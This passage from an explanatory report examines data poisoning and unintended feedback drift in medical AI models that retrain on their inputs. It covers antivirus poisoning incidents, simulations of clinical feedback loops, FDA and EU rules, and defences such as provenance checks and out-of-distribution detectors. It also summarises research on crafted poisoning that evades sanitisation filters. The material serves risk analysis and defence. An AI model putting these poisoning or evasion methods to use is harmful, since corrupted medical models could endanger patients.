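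Gmail's labels could also be wrong without an attacker. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, and many never report anything. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, carelessly selected training data could include most of those messages as legitimate mail. A medical system that treats every uncorrected prediction as confirmed would have the same weakness.

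Some companies avoid relying on users' votes. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described on its site Securelist a model trained on customers' message headers, using its existing anti-spam engine's classifications as labels. An attacker would have to make the engine misclassify messages instead of casting false votes, and the new model could learn any mistakes the engine made.

### Files made to look malicious

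On 6 March 2013, somebody fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files crafted to resemble known malware. The next day, the company's antivirus software began to treat harmless programs, including an installer for a Brother printer and an Epson service, as malware. In Microsoft's own account, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) state that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

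Antivirus companies automate malware analysis because new malware arrives too fast for people to examine every file. Microsoft's system collected samples from customers and other companies, classified them, generated detection rules, and sent the rules to customers' computers. The attackers uploaded their files to VirusTotal instead of breaking into Microsoft's system. VirusTotal is a public service that checks suspicious files and shares them with security companies.

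Microsoft learned of the problem from affected customers. Dennis Batchelder, who directed its antimalware research, told Reuters in 2015 that many of them had called to complain about the printer software, and that he needed about six hours to work out what had happened. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours.

The update in this case was a new rule, not an adjustment to a model's parameters. A system that writes rules from individual files does not average its inputs the way a stored mean does, so one crafted file can produce a bad rule, however small its share of the incoming files. The incident shows that a few hundred submissions can do wide harm through an automated pipeline, but that number cannot be used to estimate how many images would spoil a neural network.

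*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, an October 2013 presentation by Batchelder and Jia, reports that the attacks continued, with about 300 crafted clean files between 6 March and 12 April and about 2,000 junk files from 29 April. The junk files almost caused another false detection. Two crafted files also reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. AV-Test selected its own samples but ultimately trusted the companies that supplied them, which let the attacker's files in. A medical reference test set could be contaminated in the same way if its cases came from the endpoint.

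Microsoft changed its system to detect crafted clean files automatically, require a stricter match before its rules took effect, and watch for anomalies in the reports from customers' computers. It also asked companies that share samples to state where the samples came from. Batchelder and Jia then searched the previous three months for signs that someone had already used Microsoft's product to attack a chosen program. They found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

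### Labels copied from other companies

Antivirus companies had made such attacks easier by copying each other's verdicts. For an experiment it presented in January 2010, Kaspersky created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. These companies accepted Kaspersky's label, so the files didn't have to look like malware.

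Two anonymous former employees told Reuters in 2015 that Kaspersky had secretly sabotaged its rivals on and off for more than ten years, and had stepped up the sabotage when its complaints about copying changed little. Kaspersky strongly denied the allegation, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both Dr.Web and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly accepted other companies' verdicts. This statement supports the account of the experiments but not the allegation of sabotage.

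Kaspersky was itself a victim. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, which caused several companies to block legitimate programs. Representatives of the affected companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to agree on a response. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. Its former chief technology officer told Reuters that the waves stopped after AVG added special filters and improved its detection engine. The last wave came at the start of 2013. The filters may have deterred the attackers, or the attackers may have stopped for other reasons.

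In a later case that involved machine learning more directly, analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files for payment. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of a single sample and submitted them to a sample-sharing platform within a short time. Several companies classified the variants as ransomware, although most of them would not run. *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early catalogue of attacks that later grew into MITRE's ATLAS, concludes that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also files the case under poisoning. Neither source gives a model's accuracy before and after, so they don't show whether performance changed.

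### No known medical case

As of October 2026, there is no known public account of an attacker making a medical model worse through its retraining loop. None of the 11 case studies in the early catalogue of attacks is medical. The most detailed medical scenarios are in Abtahi's review, and Abtahi has called them hypothetical.

This absence is only weak evidence of safety. The attack requires a model that retrains on its inputs, and if few medical devices do so, there would be few cases even if attackers were interested. A slow decline is also much harder to notice than a chatbot praising Hitler or a printer that stops working. Tay and the antivirus attacks came to light because thousands of people saw the result within hours, while a hospital may not learn for months, if ever, that a model missed a tumour.

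Device records might not reveal an attack either. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for devices with machine learning, in which over 80 per cent involved the device capturing wrong data or none. An attacker's false data could easily be mistaken for a sensor fault. They also cite a survey of more than 966 medical devices that found 993 security vulnerabilities, 160 of which had publicly available attack code. For over 65 per cent of the authorised devices they examined themselves, the maker's public summary gave no method of security assessment or an inadequate one. These figures measure opportunities for attack and do not count actual attacks on a learning process.

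Incidents in other fields cannot be used to estimate the probability of an attack on a medical model. Spammers earn money when a filter fails, and Tay's users were entertained. It is less obvious who would gain from a general decline in a pneumonia model's performance, and the number of people who would try to cause one is unknown.

### When a useful prediction changes the record

Clinical models can get worse by retraining on data that no one has tampered with, especially if they predict patient outcomes. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to die, doctors intervene and the patient survives. The record now shows a high-risk patient with a good outcome. If the model retrains on that record without accounting for the treatment, it learns that similar patients are at low risk.

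Let p be the risk of death without extra treatment, a the proportion of warnings that doctors act on, and b the proportion of deaths that the treatment prevents. Then

recorded death rate = p × (1 − a × b)

In a hypothetical example, a system issues a warning whenever it predicts a risk of death of at least 30 per cent, and a group of patients has a 40 per cent risk. If doctors act on 75 per cent of the warnings and the treatment prevents half of the deaths, the recorded death rate is 0.40 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5), or 25 per cent. After retraining on these records, the model predicts a 25 per cent risk for similar patients, so the system stops issuing warnings for them. Without the extra treatment, 40 per cent of the next patients die.

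The table follows this example for five rounds of 1,000 patients each. The model starts with 1,000 records from before anyone used it. One version then retrains only on the latest round, and the other on all records so far.

| Round | Predicted risk, latest records only | Deaths | Predicted risk, all records | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 250 | 40% | 250 |
| 2 | 25% | 400 | 32.5% | 250 |
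| 3 | 40% | 250 | 30% | 250 |
| 4 | 25% | 400 | 28.8% | 400 |
| 5 | 40% | 250 | 31% | 250 |
| Total | | 1,550 | | 1,400 |

A locked model would have kept giving warnings, and 1,250 patients would have died. Keeping the old records delays the failure but does not prevent it.

An attacker could exploit this kind of drift. Before round 3, the model trained on all records is exactly at the limit, with 900 deaths among 3,000 patients. One invented survivor would lower the predicted risk to just below 30 per cent and stop the warnings a round early. The extra deaths in round 3 would then raise the predicted risk again, so the attacker would have changed when the failure happened, but the five-round total would still be 1,400 deaths. Real models rarely sit exactly on a threshold, but the example shows why an investigator might struggle to distinguish malicious drift from drift that nobody intended.

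### Simulations with hospital data

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, tested this mechanism in a simulation based on the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how closely simulated doctors followed a model's predictions and how well the treatments worked, then changed the recorded outcomes accordingly.

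The researchers measured performance by specificity, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model does not flag. To compare the models fairly, they set each one's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the patients who had the outcome. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9 and 39 per cent of specificity. A hospital using the retrained model would have to accept many more false alarms to flag the same proportion of the patients who die.

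The damage could also spread from one model to another. When Vaid and colleagues built a new mortality model from records that a kidney-injury model had already influenced, its specificity fell by 8 to 15 per cent. When the two models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. By using one model, a hospital could therefore spoil the training data for another it has not yet bought. Locking a model's parameters also gives only limited protection, because another model can still change the patients' outcomes.

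Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced care. In the worked example, such a record would separate the 750 treated patients, 20 per cent of whom died, from the 250 untreated patients, 40 per cent of whom died. The death rate in the untreated group would match the original risk if doctors chose at random whom to treat. In practice they do not, so the untreated patients may have been healthier to begin with, or too ill to benefit.

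The size of the loss depends on assumptions about doctors' behaviour that hospitals can rarely check in advance. The study also covered only tables of intensive-care data and yes-or-no predictions. Its results apply less directly to a model that reads X-rays, since treating pneumonia after the scan does not change whether the patient had it when scanned.

A diagnostic model faces a different problem if doctors trust it too much. Suppose it reads 1,000 X-rays, finds all 100 cases of pneumonia and wrongly flags 90 healthy patients. If radiologists accept a third of the false alarms, the record contains 130 diagnoses of pneumonia, of which 30 (23 per cent) are wrong. The next version learns from those 30 mistakes as though specialists had confirmed them, and its own mistakes then enter the record in the same way.

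In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam and colleagues studied a feedback loop in which a model's predictions influenced the labels used to train later versions, and the models degraded. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), they used "error amplification" to mean that a model's errors corrupt its future training labels. This resembles self-training on pseudo-labels, except that the labels look like a clinician's judgement, so a rule that admits only labels signed by a doctor would let them through.

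De Almeida and colleagues propose following up high-risk predictions with confirmatory tests, which addresses part of this problem because a test can overturn a false alarm. They acknowledge that their approach measures only sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the model flags. It may not measure even that, since calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many sick patients the model missed.

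More recent theoretical work examines predictions that come true because doctors act on them. If a model forecasts that a patient will do badly on an aggressive treatment, doctors may withhold it, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm a group of patients in this way while still ranking patients accurately by risk after deployment. Retraining on those records would reinforce the harmful forecast.

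They also showed that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed what happens to patients. The locked model in the worked example has changed outcomes, so it appears to have become inaccurate. It predicts a 40 per cent death rate and the hospital records 25 per cent, but the difference is entirely due to patients who survived because doctors acted on its warnings.

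## Which medical models may retrain, and what the rules require

The attacks in this report work only on medical models that retrain. For software sold as a medical device, regulatory records partly show how common such models are. Many other health models never go through device review, and hardly any public information exists about how they update.

### Locked devices and devices with a plan

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, counted 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes after release, gives a total of over 1,500 for June. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The list also doesn't record whether a model's parameters change in use, so there is no exact count of locked and adaptive devices.

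Published descriptions suggest that nearly all marketed medical AI devices are locked. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market could not adapt or change over time. *AEGIS* calls marketed devices "generally locked" after authorisation, which allows for exceptions, but no known public record identifies an authorised device that retrains itself on incoming cases and installs the result without a person's approval.

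A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists changes that a device's maker may later make without a new submission to the FDA. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers 2024 alone, reports a much higher share, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent).

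These counts are hard to reconcile. If the 168 devices all belong to the larger group, the other 626 had only 15 plans, or 2.4 per cent. The researchers may have used different versions of the FDA's list or counted different things as a plan. By either count, at least 83 per cent of the devices had no plan, so their makers need a new authorisation before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

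A PCCP does not necessarily allow a model to update itself. It may only let a maker extend a skin-lesion model to new smartphones. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under a PCCP to Fibresolve, a locked device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. Its developers retrained the model and tested it on a locked set of cases from patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developers checked that it was no worse for subgroups of patients before they deployed it. Poisoned cases could in principle enter such an update, but the retrained model would still have to pass these tests. It is not publicly known how many of the 43 plans permit automatic updates.

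### What a self-updating device would need

The FDA explained what it expects from these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a new version under the same title in August 2025. The guidance covers both updates that people approve and updates that software installs automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates but that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit what the software may change and discuss such plans with the FDA before applying.

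If the maker of a pneumonia model wanted it to retrain every month on hospital X-rays and install the result, the maker would submit a plan with the device. The plan would describe the intended change (such as higher sensitivity without lower specificity), how the maker would make and test it, and its benefits and risks. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Permission to "keep improving" would be too vague, and a model that started to report a second disease would need a new submission.

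The maker would also have to explain how it collects and labels the new X-rays. In the December 2024 text, the FDA calls for the "most suitable standard" for defining each patient's true condition. It asks whether any of the labelling is automatic, so it does not rule out pseudo-labels, but a maker would struggle to justify a model's own prediction as the most suitable standard. After authorisation, the maker could not switch from clinicians' labels to pseudo-labels without telling the FDA. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains it with a different labelling standard from the one in its plan and has to make a new submission.

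In one question, the FDA addresses poisoning directly by asking what prevents "malicious addition or deletion of data for the purpose of impacting model performance". The FDA gives this as an example of "unauthorized access or manipulation", but an outsider who uploads photographs through an ordinary account is authorised to use the inference endpoint. A maker could answer by describing its passwords and access logs, which would stop an intruder from editing the stored data but not the account holder from adding to it. The FDA also presents the question as an example of what a plan might address, and not every maker has to answer it.

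Under the FDA's testing requirements, the maker should keep the test cases away from the developers and compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparison with the original matters because a slow attack could make each version only slightly worse than the last. The plan should commit the maker to recording any test failure it cannot resolve and not installing the change that failed. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for returning to an earlier version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance, lists separate test sets, security checks on updates, monitoring and rollback criteria among the FDA's expectations.

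Makers should also state whether they will change all devices in the same way or adapt each one to its hospital or patient. This choice affects how much damage an attack could do and how many inputs it would need. Suppose an attacker adds 50 X-rays a month to a system of 100 hospitals, each of which contributes 950 genuine ones. If all the hospitals share one model, the attacker's X-rays make up 50 of 95,050, or about 0.05 per cent. If each hospital retrains its own copy and the attacker targets one of them, they make up 50 of 1,000, or 5 per cent. If the attack values lie 10 SD from the unprotected stored mean described earlier, they would shift it by about 0.005 SD in the shared model and 0.5 SD in the local one. Local updates would protect the other 99 hospitals but make the targeted hospital far easier to attack.

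### What the law requires in the United States

Much of this is advice, since "should" in FDA guidance means recommended but not required, and a maker may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The legal basis for the plans is section 515C of the US device statute, which Congress added in December 2022. It allows the FDA to authorise a plan along with a device, and changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. The FDA may also require performance standards for those changes and notification if the device does not work as intended.

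Once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker must follow it. For example, a maker can choose whether to promise to retrain only on labels from two radiologists, but must keep that promise after authorisation. Brown and Szewczyk warn that departing from the plan can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", two legal categories that expose the maker to enforcement. If the FDA is not satisfied with a plan, it can authorise the device after the maker withdraws the plan, but the maker then has no advance permission to change the device.

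Makers do not need a PCCP to retrain a model. FDA officials described the plans as "fully optional" in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), and explained that makers can still ask for authorisation of each significant change. Plans also do not cover changes too small to require a submission. If a maker concludes that a retraining run is such a change, it can release the new version without FDA review. Federal quality rules still require the maker to review, approve and document design changes, and since February 2026 these rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485. A poisoned update with a small measured effect could be released this way, although the maker's staff would have to approve it.

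Section 524B sets security requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The law requires their makers to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that keep the device secure, supply updates and list the software components they use. The section does not mention training data or poisoning. The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity, last updated in February 2026, recommends ways to meet these requirements.

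| Document | Status | Relevance to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C | Law | Allows authorised plans for later changes |
| Section 524B | Law | Requires security processes and updates for connected devices |
| Federal quality rules | Law | Require makers to approve and document design changes |
| FDA's PCCP guidance, August 2025 | Recommendation | Covers retraining data, tests and automatic updates |
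| FDA's cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Recommendation | Covers device security in general |
| FDA's lifecycle guidance, January 2025 | Draft | Names data poisoning and performance drift as risks |
| FDA's paper on generative AI devices, August 2026 | Discussion | Creates no duties |

Standards bodies also publish voluntary documents, none of which has the force of law by itself. In its PCCP guidance, the FDA refers makers to a 2022 consensus report on applying the usual method of device risk management to machine learning. The report comes from AAMI, a US standards organisation for medical technology, which published another, CR515, in 2025. The international specification ISO/TS 24971-2 also applies the same risk management method to machine learning, including models that continue to learn.

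### Performance drift in the FDA's draft

The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance of January 2025 comes closest to describing malicious performance drift. It lists data poisoning and performance drift among the risks from cyber threats. No final version was known as of October 2026.

To counter data poisoning, the FDA suggests that makers validate, authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies, check that files are intact and train the model on deliberately difficult examples. Only some of these measures would help against an outsider at the endpoint. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether the file has changed since the system stored it. If an attacker submits a photograph of a beach, its hash remains valid because the system stored exactly what the attacker sent. Authentication confirms which account sent the photograph, but not whether it shows a chest.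 Catching such an image requires checking its content.

The draft does not list separate controls for performance drift. It suggests continuously monitoring a model's performance, but lists this under forged data that attackers might use to bias or overfit a model. This may not matter much in practice, because the same monitoring would also detect other forms of drift.

The FDA also recommends that makers run at least two kinds of security test on AI devices. In fuzz testing, the tester sends malformed inputs to see whether the software fails, and in penetration testing, the tester tries to break in. Both were designed for conventional software. A retraining loop could pass them and still be open to poisoning, because an attacker can submit well-formed files without breaking in. To find that weakness, the tester would have to submit poisoned inputs, let the model retrain and then measure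 its performance, which neither test normally includes.

In the same draft, the FDA recommends that makers monitor performance after sale, but says it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that follow the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IntuitionLabs found that 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list (96.2 per cent) had a 510(k) number. The FDA can require monitoring plans for particular types of device, and makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event. A model that missed slightly more cases of pneumonia each month might never appear in the database.

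The 510(k) route has one safeguard against the spread of a bad update. A maker who wants to show equivalence to a device with a PCCP must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot use a model that has become worse through retraining as the benchmark. The updated version can serve as a benchmark only after the FDA clears it in a later submission, by which time the agency has reviewed its current performance.

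### European rules on feedback loops and poisoning

The European Union addresses both hazards in binding law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning).

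The provision on feedback loops fits a model whose warnings change the records it later learns from, as in the mortality example. The provision on poisoning fits an attacker who adds cases to those records. A system that trains on pseudo-labels could fall under both, because the attacker supplies images that the model then labels wrongly. Article 15 does not prescribe a filter or a maximum attack share, so makers and the bodies that assess them must decide what is appropriate.

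These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A device counts as high-risk under this part of the Act if an outside body must assess it before sale.

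European device law discourages automatic retraining. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* explains that an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads makers to sell static models. The AI Act already allows plans for predetermined changes, and the proposed reform would add them to device law. These plans would cover only changes that the maker can foresee at the time of application, so the reform would make retraining easier but would not allow unlimited learning.

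### Health models outside device review

US law excludes from device regulation some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided the clinician can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. This exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a pneumonia model for X-rays does not qualify. The law also excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle.

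Hospitals build risk scores from their own records, for example to predict which patients will return within a month, and can often retrain them without applying to the FDA. An outsider usually has no endpoint for submitting data, because the score takes its inputs from the health record and its labels from what later happened to the patient. An insider who can write to the record can tamper with the data more easily, particularly at a small hospital, where a few false cases make up a noticeable share of it. Such a score can also deteriorate without an attacker, in the way Vaid and colleagues simulated.

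Wearable devices often adapt to their owners. A watch may learn someone's usual resting heart rate and give an alert when it changes. If the wearer lends the watch to an athlete for a month, the stored baseline may fall, and the watch may then give false alerts or miss a real change. This would affect only the wearer unless the false readings entered a shared model, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether their products have one. Some functions on a watch, such as detecting an irregular heart rhythm, are medical devices and go through review.

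General language-model services are the easiest to reach because anyone can open an account. Some providers may use conversations for training unless the user opts out, as OpenAI may with the consumer version of ChatGPT. People ask these services about symptoms and medicines, although the providers do not generally sell them as medical devices. Hillel and colleagues' attack, which uses prompts and votes, also targets this kind of service. However, providers normally decide when to release each new version and can filter the conversations first, so these models would usually not count as adaptive.

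| Use | Device review in the US | Who could most easily poison it | Count of models that retrain on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised AI device | Yes | Someone whose cases reach the maker's training data | None |
| Hospital's own risk score | Often none | Insider with access to records | None |
| Wearable that adapts to its owner | Depends on the function | The wearer, unless data enter a shared model | None |
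| General language-model service | Usually none | Anyone with an account, if conversations enter training | None |

### How far authorisation reduces the threat

Prior authorisation is a good reason to think the attack is unlikely on current medical devices. Most are locked, few have a PCCP, and a manufacturer that wanted automatic updates would have to persuade the FDA that it can test each new version. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA also refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection, a large group of imaging products, from 510(k) review, and interprets the decision as support for PCCPs.

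This argument holds only if inputs to a "locked" model never become training data. If the maker collects them to retrain the model in-house, authorisation only replaces automatic retraining with a slower process that includes human approval. That approval can keep out holiday photographs, but it is weaker against crafted inputs because the staff may see only a good average result on the release test.

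Outsiders also have few ways to check how well makers protect the process. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the plans they examined reported all four elements they looked for, including a list of changes and an assessment of their impact. The makers of the other plans may have put the missing elements in confidential documents. In the 2024 group, 54.2 per cent of the devices had a public summary that mentioned cybersecurity, but a mention does not show that the maker considered its retraining data.

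Automated updates could also become more common. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a system that evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are a deliberate exception. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* argues that US regulators now tend to treat changes in a model as an expected part of its use. Dabek and colleagues call the low number of PCCPs a possible missed opportunity, since faster updates could improve performance. If makers respond by automating more updates, fewer people will check stored inputs and the models retrained on them before those models are used on patients, and the FDA will not review each new version.

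The argument from authorisation does not apply to models outside device review, but not all of them are easy targets. A hospital risk score is hard for a stranger to reach, and a manipulated model on a watch may harm only its wearer. The threat is least remote for language-model services, which combine open access with training on user data, although the risk there is more of particular false answers than of a general decline in medical performance.

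In its guidance, the FDA already asks makers to state in each predetermined change control plan (PCCP) whether updates will be automatic, manual or both. If the agency added that answer to its public list of authorised devices, researchers could count those permitted to update automatically.

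## Checking data before it is used for retraining

Data gating can keep an X-ray out of the next update without affecting the prediction the hospital receives for it. Rejecting the X-ray therefore does not harm that patient at the time, but it does disadvantage later patients, because the next version of the model learns nothing from the case.

The checks below are in roughly the order an input would go through them. They are compared using a hypothetical pneumonia model that receives 10,000 inputs a month, 300 of them from an attacker. Without any checks, the attacker's inputs would make up 3 per cent of the retraining data.

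### Authentication and provenance

Besides authenticating the account that sent an input, a retraining system can check the input's provenance, the record of where it came from. A scanner can sign each image with a secret key, and the system can verify the signature. The system can also reject any image that has no matching examination in the hospital's records.

These checks stop an outsider who uploads holiday photographs through an ordinary account, because no scanner produced the images and no doctor ordered them. They also detect images that someone altered in transit from the scanner. If all 300 attack inputs came from outside the hospital, none would get through.

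The checks do much less against an insider, or someone with an insider's password, who can attach false images to real examinations. A valid signature doesn't show that an image is genuine if the attacker controls the scanner. Images from phone apps often have no examination to be matched against, because patients take the pictures themselves. Strict rules also exclude genuine data. A small clinic whose old scanner cannot sign images would contribute nothing, so the model would never adapt to its patients.

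### Format and domain checks

A format check confirms that a file is in a medical image format, has the expected size, and has a header that names the right body part. The check takes almost no computation and removes careless submissions, but an attacker can pass it by saving a photograph in the right format with a false header.

A domain check examines the image itself. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested whether software could separate photographs of the back of the eye from other images, such as chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. One of its two filters calculates 39 simple features, including how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. On 15,234 test images, this filter was between 98.5 and 99.9 per cent accurate, depending on the image resolution.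 Its fastest version took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. The other filter, a neural network, was about as accurate but took roughly six times as long.

These results suggest that a simple filter can stop most unrelated images, but the test may have been easier because some image collections supplied both training and test pictures. Also, only 597 of the test images were eye photographs, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored 96 per cent. The tested filter's 98.5 per cent accuracy means it made about 230 mistakes, but does not show how many of those were rejected eye photographs.

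The brain-scan filter in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) sorted 99 of 100 images correctly, but only 50 of the 100 were images it should have rejected. Even if it caught all 50, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

Domain checks get harder as the wrong images more closely resemble the right ones. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, simple methods based on edges and brightness did poorly at distinguishing side-view chest X-rays from frontal ones. Crafted inputs can resemble genuine cases even more closely than a side view resembles a frontal one.

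### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual each input is compared with the training data and flags inputs beyond a threshold. Unlike a filter trained to recognise particular wrong images, it can in principle catch types of input that nobody anticipated.

*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest model that received an X-ray of a foot. The model returned "No finding", which a pseudo-label pipeline could have stored as a healthy chest. Three of the system's four detectors flagged the image. One did so because the model's highest probability was 0.541, below the threshold of 0.768, and another because the distance between the foot's features and those of the training images was 71.65, above the limit of 55.56. The detector that measured the entropy of the predictions did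 not flag it. The system still rejected the image because its rule requires only one detector to flag it.

Such a rule catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine images. If each detector flags 5 per cent of genuine images and they all flag the same ones, the system loses 5 per cent. If they flag images independently, it loses 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. In the monthly example, the system would lose 485 genuine X-rays in the first case and about 1,800 in the second.

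A single detector might flag 95 per cent of unrelated inputs and 5 per cent of genuine ones. Removing the flagged inputs would leave 15 of the attacker's 300 unrelated inputs and 9,215 of the 9,700 genuine ones, reducing the attack share from 3 per cent to 0.16 per cent (15 / 9,230). If the attacker instead sends crafted inputs that the detector flags only as often as genuine ones, 285 remain and the share stays at 3 per cent (285 / 9,500), while the operator still loses 485 genuine cases.

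Recent tests on medical images suggest that real attacks could fall anywhere between these two results. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 sets of tissue images, surgical videos and brain scans. It concentrated on images that resembled the training data but showed something different, such as another type of cancer or an unfamiliar surgical instrument. It also measured how many of these foreign images pass when the threshold is set to let through 95 per cent of genuine images. The table applies the averages for this measure to the attacker's 300 inputs.

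| Detector | What it uses | Foreign images that pass | Attack inputs left | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Feature distances in several layers of the network | 12.0% | 36 | 0.39% |
| ViM | Features and class scores | 48.8% | 146 | 1.56% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training images | 62.6% | 188 | 2.00% |
| MSP | The model's confidence | 91.7% | 275 | 2.90% |

The last two columns are illustrative, since Gutbrod and colleagues did not test attacks. The result for MDSEns is also less reassuring than it looks, because they found that it depended heavily on differences in scanners and staining. MDSEns separated images almost perfectly when the cell type, species and scanner all differed, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. Such a detector could reject genuine images from a new scanner, which the model needs for retraining, and accept misleading images from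 a familiar one.

The surgical model's confidence was a poor guide to whether an image was familiar. When the model identified an instrument as a "grasper", its average confidence was 79 per cent on familiar images and 94 per cent on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. A pipeline that keeps only confident pseudo-labels would have favoured the pig images. Even images from unrelated procedures, such as eye surgery, tended to receive higher confidence than familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) notes that many detectors of unfamiliar data also fail on tables of medical data.

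### Attackers who know the filter

Nobody had designed the images in these tests to get past a detector. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who design poisoned data to evade filters. They tested five common data sanitisation methods, which remove suspicious cases before training. Each method discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of every class. Earlier attacks failed against these filters, but the new attacks got through. With poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, a spam classifier's error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

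Some filters flagged isolated points, so the attackers placed their points close together. Other filters measured each point's distance from its class average, and the attackers evaded these by searching for the most harmful points inside the accepted region. The poisoned points did not have to fit the final model badly, so a rule that discards badly fitted cases could miss them. One version of the attack took only 27 seconds of computing to raise the model's error rate on the spam data to 17 per cent.

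The attackers in these experiments knew the training data, the test data and the filter, far more than an outsider with an account would know. The classifiers were also linear. Koh and colleagues note that a human expert might still have recognised the poisoned points as strange, because the attacks only had to satisfy statistical rules.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines when a defence can stop such an attacker if the data arrive in a stream. The attacker adds inputs and leaves the genuine ones in place, as an outsider at an inference endpoint would. The model is again a linear classifier, and the attacker tries to move its weights to a chosen target.

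| Defence | What it accepts | When an attack succeeds quickly | When no attack can reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Inputs whose features are not too large overall | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Inputs within a norm limit, with labels from an annotator | Small, correctly labelled inputs exist that push towards the target | No mixture of correctly labelled inputs points towards the target |
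| Distance to centroid | Inputs near the average of their class | The accepted region includes the point where all features are zero | The region is small enough that every accepted input pushes away from the target |
| Slab | Inputs near their class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | The accepted band includes the zero point | The band excludes the zero point and the target would reverse the classifier along that line |

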